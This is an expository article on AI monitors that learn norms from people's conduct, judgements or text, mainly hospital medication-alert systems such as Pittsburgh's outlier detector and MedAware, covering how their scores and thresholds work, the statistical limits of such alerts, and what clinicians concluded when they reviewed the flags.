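# AI systems that monitor people against norms learned from people

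## What these systems are and where their norms come from

Some AI systems learn what is normal or acceptable from people's actions, judgments or writing, and then monitor people against that standard. They check prescriptions and laboratory orders, watch drivers' eyes, screen logins and office conduct, and compare judges' rulings with past rulings. When someone departs from the learned pattern, the system flags the act, and the consequences depend on who sees the flag.

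One such system runs in the intensive-care units of UPMC, a hospital group in Pittsburgh. Its models learn from the records of thousands of past patients which drugs and tests doctors usually order for a patient in a given state. A 2022 NIH grant summary, *Learning alerting models for clinical care from EMR data and human knowledge*, describes one of its alerts. A patient with a new liver was taking tacrolimus, which keeps the immune system from attacking the organ. After a complication the surgeons operated again, and nobody reordered the tacrolimus. Similar patients usually get the drug at that point, so the system raised an alert to reorder it. The system did this without anyone writing a rule about tacrolimus after repeat surgery. In 2022 the system still ran silently, but a trial that began in June 2025, *Real-time NOMA Evaluation* (2025), now passes some of its alerts to the bedside.

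### What is usual and what is right

The tacrolimus alert is a good one because the usual order was also the right order. The word "norm" can mean either what is usual or what is right. Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Compass*, define a norm as a rule or expectation of behaviour that members of a social group share, but note that the word can also mean the group's observed average behaviour. Psychologists call what people in a group usually do a descriptive norm, and what people in the group think one ought to do an injunctive norm. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, call these the "is" and the "ought" of social norms, and warn that people easily confuse them because groups often do what they approve of.

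Researchers tested the effect of descriptive norms (what people usually do) separately from that of injunctive norms (what people approve of) in a hospital parking garage. They either cleaned the floor or covered it with litter, put a handbill under the windscreen wiper of every car, and watched what 139 returning visitors did with it. The garage had no bins. In the littered garage 41% dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 11% in the clean one, although most people disapprove of littering in either setting. Some of the visitors had just seen a stranger, who was working with the researchers, walk past and drop a handbill, which drew their attention to the floor. Among them, 54% littered in the littered garage and 6% in the clean one. The descriptive norm therefore influenced behaviour even when it conflicted with the injunctive one, and it had more influence when something drew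 attention to it. An alert that an order on a hospital ward is unusual also draws attention to what others usually do, though a ward is a very different setting from a garage.

A system that learns only from past orders learns a descriptive norm. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues in Pittsburgh (2013) acknowledge in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* that a statistically unusual action does not always make a helpful alert, but they hypothesize that such actions are errors often enough to be worth one. Visweswaran, Mezger and colleagues (2010), reporting an earlier pilot by the same group in *Identifying Deviations from Usual Medical Care using a Statistical Approach*, assume that past records reflect the local standard of care, while granting that a doctor may depart from usual care deliberately and with good reason. The step from "unusual" to "probably wrong" therefore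 rests on an empirical assumption that could hold in one hospital and fail in another.

### Conduct, judgements and text

Some systems learn norms from records of conduct, such as orders in a hospital database, logins, steering movements and past court rulings. The system treats each record as a demonstration, an example of how people act. Demonstrations are plentiful because institutions collect them anyway, but they provide little evidence of what people approve of. *NormGym* (2026), a benchmark for whether a newcomer can pick up a community's unfamiliar norms, defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by sanctions that others can observe. On that account, watching people comply only narrows down which norm might be in force, whereas seeing someone get punished is direct evidence of what the community will not accept. A table of drug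 orders contains many examples of compliance and hardly any of punishment.

People can read descriptions of acts and label them, which gives a model explicit judgements to learn from that conduct alone does not provide. *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (2024) describes the common method, which is to take a language model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on situations paired with moral verdicts. Delphi, a publicly available system of this type, answers a one-sentence situation with a word such as "rude", "ok", "wrong" or "expected". It has no surrounding context, which is a serious handicap for a monitor because whether an act is acceptable often depends on what happened just before. The labels also reflect the views of the people who assigned them, who may not belong to the group being monitored.

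The remaining source is text, including guidelines, company policies, case law, and plain sentences addressed to the system. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) presents a method for ordinary people to teach a system norms in everyday language. The method is designed to distinguish what people normally do from what they should do, which is difficult because the wording of a norm often doesn't make clear which is meant. Cheng and colleagues classified norms by whether their wording describes a practice or prescribes one, and some fit both categories, including a Chilean norm that it is acceptable to arrive slightly late at social gatherings but not at business meetings.

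A learned norm is a standard that a system derives from any of these sources. A written rule is a standard that someone stated explicitly, such as a dose limit or a maximum time with eyes off the road. A guideline can be a source of either. If a programmer copies its dose limit into the software, the software applies a written rule. If a model instead infers from the guideline what good care looks like, that standard is a learned norm.

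Hospitals used written rules first, and *Assessing the International Transferability of a Machine Learning Model* reported that the vast majority of deployed medication alerts were rule-based. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues list two advantages of such rules: they rest on clinical knowledge, and software can apply them easily. But experts must write each rule by hand, the rules cover only a small part of what can go wrong, and hospitals often retire them because they produce too many false alerts. Learned norms cover far more of what can go wrong and require far less work from experts.

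Norms learned from data can't be read the way written rules can. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) notes that, for artificial agents that must obey norms themselves, learning from data copes well with complex environments, but nobody can guarantee exactly what the agent has learned. The same holds for systems that monitor people. When a model scores a doctor's order as improbable, the doctor has no written rule to look up and dispute, as they would if the order had exceeded a dose limit.

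### Whose conduct counts as normal

Every norm learned from conduct has a reference group, the people whose past conduct defines normal. The group can be a whole country, as in *A Probabilistic Model for Reducing Medication Errors*, which used 103.5 million prescriptions from Taiwan's national health insurance database. It can also be a set of peers. The Pittsburgh models learn from doctors at local hospitals, and according to *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, learned models pick up the prescribing patterns of particular medical specialties. The group can even be one person, as when security software compares someone's logins with their own earlier ones.

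Who gets flagged depends on whose behavior sets the norm. A system that uses a national norm will flag a specialist with unusual patients, even if every order is correct. Using a norm learned from the specialist's peers avoids this, but if a whole department has drifted into a bad habit, the habit becomes the norm and the system won't flag anyone there for it. A system that compares people with their own past is the least likely to flag someone who has always behaved badly, but it is likely to flag an honest employee whose work looks different because they have just changed jobs.

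Designers of security systems try to get around this by combining groups. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from the bank Wells Fargo that models the usual logins of each user, role and device, and also compares users with their peers. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) tracks each employee's usual rate of logins and downloads, but for exported data it scores only people who stand out from colleagues in similar roles. Such combinations don't guarantee accuracy. When Ghantasala and colleagues tested a reduced version of their design on real records of a simulated attack, it scored 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while two simpler methods scored 0.76. The design also relies on the assumption that most of what people did in the learning period was harmless, and every system that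 learns from conduct needs some version of that assumption.

Norms learned from a group of people depend on when the data was collected as well as who was in the group. The models that Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues tested learned from heart-surgery patients treated from 2002 to 2004, then assessed the care of patients from 2005 and 2006. A gap of a year or two may be tolerable in medicine, but social norms can change faster. *Reading the Room* (2026) argues that they change too quickly, and differ too much between communities, for a language model's stored knowledge to keep up.

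### From a score to an alert

A model usually produces a score for how far an act departs from the norm. In the Pittsburgh work, which uses a method called conditional outlier detection, the score reflects how unlikely the action is for a patient in that condition, based on past records. Someone then has to pick a threshold, and the system puts a flag on any act whose score crosses it. A flag shown to a person is an alert, and dismissing an alert and carrying on is an override.

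People have to choose the threshold for raising an alert, because the data don't determine it. Visweswaran and colleagues flagged a missing drug when their model put the chance of the patient receiving it within the first day at 80% or more, and the patient had not received it. That gave 53 flags in 3,000 admissions, or roughly one alert a day for every 57 patients. In a later and much broader study, *Data-driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU*, Hauskrecht, Visweswaran and colleagues started with the number of alerts they wanted and set the thresholds to match. They capped the alerts for each drug or test at 5% of the rate at which doctors ordinarily order it, and estimated that the system would raise 0.55 to 0.95 alerts per patient per day. Much of the increase must come from covering many more drugs and tests, but the choice of threshold also has a large effect on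 how many alerts a unit's staff have to deal with each day.

The threshold can also vary from person to person. In the *Hybrid* framework, employees the system rates as less trustworthy trigger an alert at a lower score, and a person's earlier alerts, whether true or false, affect how easily they trigger the next one.

Overrides are common. For rule-based medication systems, *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* cites override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. An override rate is hard to interpret by itself because it doesn't show how often doctors were right to ignore the advice.

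Few deployed systems get their norms from only one kind of source. The Pittsburgh detector comes close, because it learns its norm from conduct. AI Consult, a tool in Kenyan clinics, uses a large language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to read and write ordinary language) to check clinicians' notes against national guidelines, so it combines a norm learned from text with written rules. An in-car camera uses a learned model to estimate where the driver is looking, but the time limit for looking away is a written rule, which in the European Union is set by law. Even in the Pittsburgh pilot, the researchers added an exception by hand. They did not count a missed painkiller as an omission if the patient had received a clinically similar one.

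### What happens to a flag

An institution can respond to a flag by warning the person who acted, recording the flag for later study, reporting it to a superior, or blocking the act. One system can combine these responses. In the Wells Fargo design, a flag may trigger a report whose urgency rises with the severity of the threat, or a signal that changes how other systems behave. A service may also use the score to decide whether to allow a login.

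The UPMC trial, *Real-time NOMA Evaluation*, compares two of these uses. In one arm, the alerts stay hidden and serve only as a record. In the other, they serve as very mild warnings. An intensive-care clinician first reads each alert with the patient's file and, if it looks relevant, contacts the clinician in charge of treatment, who decides what to do, if anything.

A doctor can ignore a warning, but an employee cannot ignore a failed login, and an employee whose flag goes straight to a manager may not even learn of it. Findings about one use therefore carry over poorly to the others. If doctors accept half of the warnings they see, we can infer something about the warnings, but very little about how the same doctors would prescribe if every flag went to the head of department.

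### What could go wrong

A norm learned from past practice may harden into a standard that resists justified change, a problem called norm entrenchment. Some of this happens without any machine. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) conjectures that an established norm is sustained by several self-reinforcing feedback loops. A monitoring system could add another. The first doctors to adopt a better treatment are necessarily unusual, so the system will flag them just as it flags a doctor who has made a mistake.

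Another complaint is paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices, without consent, for that person's own good. It fits some of these systems better than others. A camera that alerts drivers to look at the road protects the drivers as well as everyone else on it. A doctor who receives the tacrolimus alert might reasonably feel second-guessed, but this isn't paternalism toward the doctor, because the alert protects the patient.

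Visweswaran and colleagues list periodic automatic retraining as an advantage of their system, and Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues say the same of their system's ability to take in new records and so keep up with usual practice. But once alerts reach the bedside, some of those new records will contain orders that doctors placed because of an alert. Retraining on them creates a feedback loop, in which the model learns from conduct that its own alerts have changed. Doctors and the model would then agree more and more often, which would look like success whether or not patients were better off.

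## How a system learns a norm from conduct and scores a departure

Ordinary outlier detection looks for records unlike most others, so it tends to turn up patients with a rare disease or a strange combination of symptoms, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Outlier-based clinical monitoring and alerting*. Hospitals already know that these patients are unusual, and their care can still be routine. The Pittsburgh group's conditional outlier detection instead looks for unusual decisions, which can also occur in the care of routine patients.

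*Conditional Outlier Detection for Clinical Alerting* (Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues, 2010) describes a heart-surgery patient who has taken the blood thinner heparin for six days. The patient's count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot, is low and still falling. This can be a life-threatening reaction to heparin, and doctors would typically order an HPF4 test to confirm it. Most patients never need this test, so its absence is unusual only when a patient is on heparin and has falling platelets.

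### From a patient record to an alert

The software first cuts each patient's record at a series of time points. In the 2013 version, Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues cut the records at 8:00 every morning. Each cut pairs everything the record held about the patient up to that moment with what the doctors did over the next 24 hours. The records of 4,486 heart-surgery patients yielded 51,492 such pairs. The group acknowledge that daily cuts work badly for drugs such as epinephrine, which doctors give in emergencies for a short-lived effect.

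Some patients have been in hospital for two days and others for a month, so the software then reduces each history to a fixed-length list of numbers, the patient's state x. A blood test contributes up to 28 numbers, including the latest value, the slope since the previous one, and the highest and lowest values so far. A drug contributes four, including whether the patient is taking it now and how long ago the doctors last changed the order. The full list had 9,282 numbers covering 335 laboratory tests, 407 drugs and 36 kinds of procedure, but it left out the doctors' written notes.

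Next comes a model of the probability p(a | x) that doctors take action a for a patient in state x. The group fitted a separate model for every drug and test. The 2010 pilot by Visweswaran and colleagues used only five facts about each patient: the diagnosis at admission, age, sex, which intensive-care unit the patient was in, and a score for how ill the patient was. Their method, logistic regression, multiplies each fact by a weight, adds the results into a total z, and converts the total into a probability:

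p(a | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The software chooses the weights that best fit past orders. The 2013 version used a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates the cases where doctors placed the order from the cases where they didn't. The software then estimated the probability from how often doctors had placed the order for past patients who fell on the same side of the boundary, at a similar distance from it. A model with thousands of numbers to choose from can easily fit chance patterns in the data, so each model could use at most 15 groups of related numbers, such as all the numbers about platelets.

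Many medical decisions were hard to predict. The group kept a model only if it scored at least 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which left 197 of the 335 models for missing tests and 278 of the 407 for missing drugs. The pilot's threshold was 0.80, and predicted probabilities also had to match the real frequencies. Only nine of 152 drug models met both requirements. The system therefore has no learned norm for much of what doctors do, so a doctor cannot take the absence of an alert as evidence that an order was sound.

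The surviving models score what doctors actually did:

anomaly score = 1 − p(a | x)

Suppose the model gives a 90% chance that doctors will order the HPF4 test, and nobody orders it. Not ordering it had a probability of 10%, so this deviation of omission scores 0.9. If doctors continue a drug when the model gave a 5% chance that they would, this deviation of commission scores 0.95.

The software can only establish that an order is missing once the 24 hours are over, and by then the patient's condition may have changed. It therefore scores the action against both yesterday's state and today's, and uses the smaller score for the alert. If yesterday's score was 0.9 but the platelets have since recovered and today's score is 0.2, the alert score is 0.2 and the software sends no alert. This avoids pointless alerts, but an omission can go unreported for most of a day.

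The last step is the threshold. The cap on alerts that Hauskrecht, Visweswaran and colleagues used in their later intensive-care study follows a simple formula:

alert rate = α × how often doctors take the action

With α at 0.05, a drug that doctors order on 40% of patient-days can raise alerts on up to 2% of all patient-days. This limit controls the workload, but it is unrelated to how many orders are wrong. If doctors had forgotten the drug twice as often in the records used to set the threshold, the limit would hardly have changed.

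### Copies of ordinary records and personal baselines

Other monitors learn to copy ordinary records. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record x into a much shorter code and then rebuilds it as x̂. If it has trained on ordinary cases, it rebuilds familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. The reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the record and its copy, serves as the score:

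error = ‖x − x̂‖²

Oh and Iyengar (2019), in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that such detectors typically need sequences of a fixed length, which is awkward for conduct with no natural beginning or end. The method also brings back the problem the Pittsburgh group set out to avoid. An employee who follows the correct procedure on a very unusual day produces an unusual record, which the network will reproduce poorly.

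A personal baseline deals with differences between people by comparing each person with their own past. The simplest score is

z = (current value − the person's own average) / the person's own standard deviation

A drowsiness detector can use a driver's blinking or steering at the start of the trip as a baseline and score later departures from it. People blink at very different rates, so a single standard for everyone would flag some alert drivers and miss some sleepy ones. But if a driver sets off tired, the baseline will already reflect that tiredness.

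Designers must also decide whether the baseline should move. *Real-time alerting system for COVID-19 and other stress events using wearable data* describes both options for heart rate. One detector uses a person's first 744 hours, about a month, as the baseline and tests each later hour against it. It gives a red alert if unusual readings continue for more than five hours in a day, and a yellow one if they are briefer. The other detector uses a moving 28-day baseline and keeps a running total of deviations, so many small ones can add up to an alarm. A fixed baseline goes out of date when someone's life changes. A moving one adapts to such changes, but it also adapts to conduct that worsens slowly enough.

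### Workflows and unwritten coding rules

Much office work follows a sequence of steps, and process mining learns that sequence from event logs, the time-stamped records that business software keeps of who did what to which case. The software counts how often each step follows each other step, drops the rare transitions, and joins the rest into a workflow. It then replays each case through the workflow and counts the steps that are missing or out of place. Suppose 970 of 1,000 invoices went from request to approval to payment, and 30 went straight from request to payment. If the analyst sets the software to drop transitions that occur in fewer than 5% of cases, it counts the 30 unapproved payments as violations. If the cut-off is 2%, the workflow includes going straight from request to payment, and the software flags none of the 30.

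Software engineers had a version of this idea by 2001. Large operating systems such as Linux depend on many coding rules that nobody has written down, so Engler, Chen and colleagues (2001), in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, inferred the rules from the code itself. Their program started from templates such as "a call to A must be followed by a call to B" and counted how often the code complied. If the code pairs two calls 999 times out of 1,000, the exception is probably a bug. They ranked suspected bugs with the statistic

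z = (e/n − 0.9) / √(0.9 × 0.1 / n)

where the code follows the rule e times out of n. A rule that the code follows 990 times in 1,000 scores 9.5, while one that it follows 99 times in 100 scores only 3, because a pattern in fewer cases could more easily be a coincidence. At first the group set a threshold for which rules to believe, and found that a low one drowned them in false alarms and a high one found nothing interesting. They did much better by ranking the suspected bugs, reading from the top, and stopping when the false alarms became too frequent.

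The same program also looked for contradictions, which it could find without knowing what most of the code did. One Linux driver checked whether a memory address was empty, found that it was, and tried to use it anyway. Either the check or the use had to be wrong, and the program could report this without working out which. Together, the two approaches found hundreds of bugs in Linux and another operating system, OpenBSD. A hospital monitor could use contradictions too. If a chart records a penicillin allergy and the doctor orders penicillin, something is wrong, however often it happens.

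Engler and colleagues had to assume that "Programmers are usually right" wherever their method relied on counting. That assumption was fairly safe for them, because the systems mostly worked and the developers could examine each reported bug and fix it. It is much harder to establish afterwards that a doctor's decision was wrong.

### Inferring what people are trying to do

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the goals behind conduct. It represents a goal as a reward function, which gives a number r(s, a) to each action a in each situation s, and it looks for the rewards that would make the observed behaviour sensible. In the version that Oh and Iyengar built on, the probability of a whole course of action depends on its total reward R:

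p(course of action) = e^R / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The program adjusts the rewards until the courses people took score higher than the alternatives it generates. To monitor someone, it computes the reward of each new action, subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. Oh and Iyengar flagged anything below −2. They also kept ten estimates of the reward so the system could withhold a flag when the estimates disagreed too much, and perhaps pass the case to a person.

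The method was tested on location data. For each of ten people, the system learned a separate reward function and then had to detect other people's journeys mixed in with their own. In one journey that did belong to the person, the score dropped during an odd detour and recovered on the way back. For 442 taxi drivers in Porto, the system learned a single shared reward function. Trips of more than 50 minutes counted as anomalies, and their ends were cut off so that length alone wouldn't identify them. The method beat four others, including two autoencoders. None of these anomalies was misconduct, so the test shows that the method can find unusual journeys but not that it can find bad ones.

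*Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the approach to autonomous vehicles, and medical researchers have used it to infer doctors' goals. But the method normally assumes that people already pursue their goals well. A review, *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, warns that recorded treatment decisions may not be optimal, and *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* lists the same assumption as a requirement of the method. If most doctors give too much of a drug, the method may infer that they value whatever the extra dose achieves.

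One response to mistakes in the examples is to remove the worst ones before learning from the rest. Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, inferred goals from intensive-care records, discarded the courses of treatment that departed most from the consensus, and inferred the goals again. The benefit varied by disease, and the effects differed between demographic groups. This pruning removes rare mistakes but leaves common ones, because they are part of the consensus.

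### Learning from who gets punished

All the methods so far learn from what people do, but norm identification can also use how others react. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) infers norms from the plans that people follow, but its basic form handles occasional violations poorly. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) combines evidence from compliance, violations and sanctions. A newcomer can often recognise a sanction, such as one person shouting angrily at another, before knowing the rule behind it.

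The method keeps the odds that each candidate norm exists, compared with there being no norms, and updates them after every observation:

new odds = old odds × p(observation | norm) / p(observation | no norms)

In the simulations, observers noticed 99% of violations and punished 99% of those they noticed. At every step, there was also a 1% chance that someone would be punished without cause. An act is therefore punished about 98% of the time if a norm forbids it, and 1% of the time if no norm does. Seeing one such act punished multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 98, so odds of 0.5 become 49. Then seeing the same act go unpunished divides the odds by about 50, which makes them roughly even.

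These figures depend heavily on how reliably people punish. If they punished only one violation in twenty, a punishment would multiply the odds by about six, and an unpunished violation would lower them by only 5%. A monitor in a workplace that tolerates most lapses would need far more observations.

Cranefield and colleagues tested their method on simulated agents moving through a network of 35 points. When the agents broke the norms 30% of the time, a new agent guided by what the method had inferred from 20 observations complied in 67% of its plans. The figure was 5% for a method that learned only from violations and zero for one that assumed near-total compliance. The comparison may have favoured the new method, since the researchers wrote the norms in its own formal language. The new method also needed a list of candidate norms to start from. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using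 MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) later removed that restriction for a simulated robot task.

### How many flags are right

Whichever method produces the score, most of a monitor's flags can be wrong even if it catches most errors and rarely flags sound conduct. Suppose 100 of 10,000 orders are wrong, and the system flags 60 of them (60%) and 99 of the 9,900 sound orders (1%). Only 60 of the 159 flags point to an error, so the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right, is 38%.

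The result depends on how common errors are. If only 10 of the 10,000 orders were wrong and the system worked just as well, it would flag six errors and about 100 sound orders, and its positive predictive value would fall to about 6%. One of the standard detectors in Oh and Iyengar's test shows the same pattern with real data. It found 61% of the ten individuals' unusual journeys, but only 15% of its flags were right. Hospital panels have judged roughly half of the Pittsburgh alerts they reviewed to be useful.

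An average can also hide who receives the false alarms. Suppose specialists place 990 of the 9,900 sound orders. Their patients are unusual, so the system wrongly flags 5.5% of these orders, compared with 0.5% of other doctors' sound orders. The specialists then place a tenth of the sound orders but receive about 54 of the 99 false alarms.

Alerts will also be right much less often for specialists than for the other doctors. If specialists also make a tenth of the errors, and the system catches 60% of them as before, six of the about 60 alerts they see will be right, or one in ten. For the other doctors, 54 of about 99 will be right. A hospital that reports a positive predictive value of 38% is giving a figure that is too high for specialists and too low for everyone else.

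### Why some mistakes are invisible and some good decisions get flagged

Better models would improve these numbers, but some errors come from using frequency as the standard.

A system that learns its norm from conduct can miss a common mistake. Suppose doctors wrongly leave out a drug for 30% of the patients who need it, and nothing in the records separates these patients from the others. An accurate model then gives a 70% probability that the drug will be given, which is below the 80% threshold that Visweswaran and colleagues used for missing drugs, so the system flags none of the omissions. More data will only make the 70% estimate more precise. If the mistake spreads to 95% of doctors, a system that flags actions with a probability of 5% or less will flag the doctors who correctly give the drug.

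The system flags acts that are rare but right, often because its data don't include the reason for them. One of the alerts that reviewers rejected in the 2013 Pittsburgh study recommended heparin for a patient two days after heart surgery. Patients at that stage normally receive it, but this one was going back into surgery because of persistent bleeding, which heparin makes worse. The bleeding was recorded only in the written notes. Suppose that 2% of patients with the same data are bleeding and doctors rightly withhold heparin from them, while doctors forget to give it to 1% of the others. The probability of "no heparin" is then about 3%, so every such case scores 0.97, and two-thirds of the flags are for correct decisions.

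The same thing can happen when a system infers goals. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which doctors always give one treatment for low blood pressure and another for high. If the dataset leaves out blood pressure, the method may classify 25% of the doctors as choosing badly, although all of them are following the same sensible rule. Recording more facts helps in cases like this, but not when the circumstances are so rare that there are hardly any past examples. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues left out tests and drugs used in fewer than 20 patients.

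A system that learns from past conduct can flag a better new practice until it becomes common. Suppose a hospital's system learns from the last five years of orders and flags any treatment with a probability below 5%. A better treatment appears and accounts for 20% of orders for the condition in its first year. Even if the hospital retrains the system at the end of that year, the new treatment makes up only 4% of the five-year record, so the system still flags it. Doctors who stop giving the old drug have a similar problem, because the system treats the change as an omission. A system trained on a shorter record would adapt faster, but it would have fewer examples of everything else and would also accept a new bad habit sooner.

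### What could tell these cases apart

A forgotten order, a justified exception and an early use of a better treatment can all have a probability of 2%, so no threshold can separate them. *Temporal Patterns in Hospital Performance Indicators in the Chilean Public Hospital System* similarly argues that when a whole hospital is an outlier, this may reflect better practice, worse practice, a different mix of patients or a quirk of coding, so it should prompt an inquiry rather than a penalty.

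Outcomes are the most direct extra evidence. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* describes British audits that can judge hospitals and individual doctors by complication and death rates as well as by how they deliver care. Good results from an unusual treatment are a reason to stop flagging it, and poor results from a common one suggest that the common practice may be the mistake. But outcomes arrive late, and doctors often save unusual treatments for their sickest patients, which makes the treatments look worse than they are. Comparing outcomes also requires so many patients that a practice is no longer very new by the time it can be judged this way. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall in complications from 10% to 5% takes more than 400 patients on each treatment.

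Doctors' stated reasons are available sooner, and a system that could read the notes would have had the information about the bleeding patient. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses written accounts of care as evidence of what good treatment looks like and learns from comparisons between courses of treatment, so it doesn't have to treat every recorded decision as a good example. *Smart Imitator* likewise sorts doctors' ways of treating patients into optimal, suboptimal and nonoptimal before inferring what doctors should aim for. Stated reasons are most useful for recognising justified exceptions and less useful for catching a common mistake, because doctors who share a mistaken belief will all write down the same convincing reason.

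Sanctions, like the labels human judges give to described acts, are evidence of what people approve of. If pharmacists keep sending back a very common order, that suggests the order is a common mistake, which a system that looked only at frequency would miss. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) notes that sanctions are both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to comply with it, so a group that punishes an act will leave fewer examples of it to learn from. Colleagues can disapprove of a better treatment as well as a careless one, so a system that learns from sanctions may penalize the first doctors to use the better treatment twice, for being unusual and for being reprimanded.

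## Expert reviews of what learned monitors flag in hospitals

An improbable order may be a slip, a justified exception or an improvement, so researchers usually ask clinicians to judge the flagged cases. Most of the published evidence on learned monitors in hospitals comes from such reviews. Across studies, clinicians approved between a quarter and about nine in ten of the flags. Much of that spread comes from differences in which flags the reviewers saw and what they had to decide.

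### The Pittsburgh panels

For the 2010 pilot, Visweswaran and colleagues gave 23 intensive-care physicians a paper questionnaire with 24 short case summaries. In 12 cases, the patient had not received a drug that the model rated at least 80% likely. In the other 12, the model had given the missing drug a medium or low probability. The physicians knew that a computer had flagged some of the cases, but not which ones. They rated how appropriate the missing drug was and how useful an alert would be, both on a five-point scale.

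The doctors' ratings tended to rise with the model's probabilities for all six drugs, but the strength of the relation varied. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the average correlation for appropriateness was 0.81 for octreotide, a drug used against some kinds of internal bleeding, and 0.31 for a common painkiller. Each figure comes from 23 doctors rating the same four patients, which is enough to gauge doctors' opinions of those patients but too few patients to generalize much to others. The group estimated that doctors would act on at most 38% of such alerts, which would change the care of about one intensive-care patient in 150.

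In the much larger 2013 study, Hauskrecht and colleagues recruited 15 doctors, 12 of them fellows still training in their specialty, to review 222 alerts about 100 heart-surgery patients. Three doctors assessed each alert and said whether it was useful and whether they would act on it. A majority judged 121 alerts (55%) useful and 114 (51%) worth acting on.

One of the good alerts concerned levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone that the patient had taken before surgery. The hospital order covered one week, and nobody renewed it when the patient stayed longer. One of the bad alerts recommended stopping the blood thinner warfarin. Tests showed that the patient's blood was clotting more slowly than normal, but the patient had a mechanical heart valve and needed it to clot even more slowly.

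Reviewers found 66% of the 99 highest-scoring alerts useful, compared with 25% of the lowest-scoring ones. But the score is only a rough guide to quality. A randomly chosen useful alert would score higher than a randomly chosen useless one 64% of the time. Of the 99 highest-scoring alerts, 70 also concerned laboratory tests that nobody had ordered, the kind of alert reviewers liked best. The difference was smaller for drug alerts. Reviewers approved 15 of the 29 highest-scoring drug alerts (52%) and 39 of the 92 lower-scoring ones (42%). An extra blood test is usually a small burden on a patient, which may make it easy for reviewers to approve one.

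The rate on a working ward could be quite different from the overall 55%, because the group chose the 222 alerts from 4,870 candidates and deliberately favoured those with high scores. The reviewers also disagreed enough that three other doctors would have approved a somewhat different set of alerts. Two doctors gave the same verdict on usefulness for between 59% and 80% of alerts, depending on the pair. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is complete, ranged from 0.18 to 0.60.

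Hauskrecht and colleagues got similar results when they moved from heart surgery to intensive care in general. They first had 16 physicians assess 400 alerts about missing orders. The physicians judged 52% of the alerts correct, including 44% of those about drugs and 66% of those about tests. For a later evaluation, the group trained its models on 16,500 intensive-care cases, ran them on another 8,158, and had 18 clinicians assess 240 of the alerts. The clinicians judged 44% to 71% correct. Alerts about tests were again judged correct more often (44% to 75%) than alerts about drugs (31% to 61%).

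### Outlier screening of prescriptions

MedAware, an Israeli company, sells software based on a similar idea. It learns which patients usually receive each drug and flags orders for patients who don't fit. Schiff, Volk and colleagues (2017), in *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system*, ran this kind of screening on five years of records from 747,985 outpatients of practices linked to two American academic medical centres. The screening produced 15,693 alerts, and the researchers checked 300 of them against the patients' charts. Three-quarters were valid, meaning they identified a potential medication error, and three-quarters of the valid ones were clinically useful. About 56% of the sample was therefore useful, close to the Pittsburgh figure.

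A second review of MedAware alerts, *Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors* (2020), sampled 300 of 10,668. Reviewers found 92% accurate based only on the structured data in the record, and 79.7% valid when they considered the clinical picture. TechTarget reported that they rated only half of medium or high value. The success rate therefore depends on the standard used. The centres' existing alert system would not have produced 68.2% of the MedAware alerts, which is good evidence that a learned norm can find problems that written rules miss.

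Doctors in these two studies never saw the alerts in time to act on them, but at Sheba Medical Center in Israel the software ran live. The hospital studied the results in one medical ward over 16 months. Siwicki reported in *Sheba Medical Center validates machine learning-based meds decision support tech* that the software raised alerts on only 0.4% of prescriptions. The ward's staff considered 89% of the alerts accurate and 80% useful, and 43% of them led to changes in later orders. Six in ten alerts were prompted by a change in the patient's condition after the pharmacy had dispensed the drug, rather than by a mistake in the original order.

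These figures are better than any from Pittsburgh, but the hospital was not a neutral judge, because it had helped to tune the software that its staff graded. Gadi Segal, who led the study, said in a press release on BioSpace, *Sheba Medical Bolsters Patient Safety Practices With MedAware®'s Medication Safety Platform*, that the hospital had worked with the company to "hone its accuracy for our demographics and practice patterns". The study also covered only one ward, so it can't show how many of the orders doctors would have changed anyway. Doctors often stop a drug without any alert when a blood test shows that it has become unsafe.

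*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that MedAware produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than Sheba's older rule-based system and over eight times as many prescribing changes. The second number is probably a rate per alert, because Segal said that doctors ignore nearly 95% of rule-based alerts, and MedAware's 43% is about eight times the remaining 5%. If so, the older system, with a hundred times as many alerts, still changed more than ten times as many orders in total. It also interrupted doctors far more often, but a hospital that switched off its rules because of the eightfold figure could lose most of those changes.

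### Errors that no alert marks

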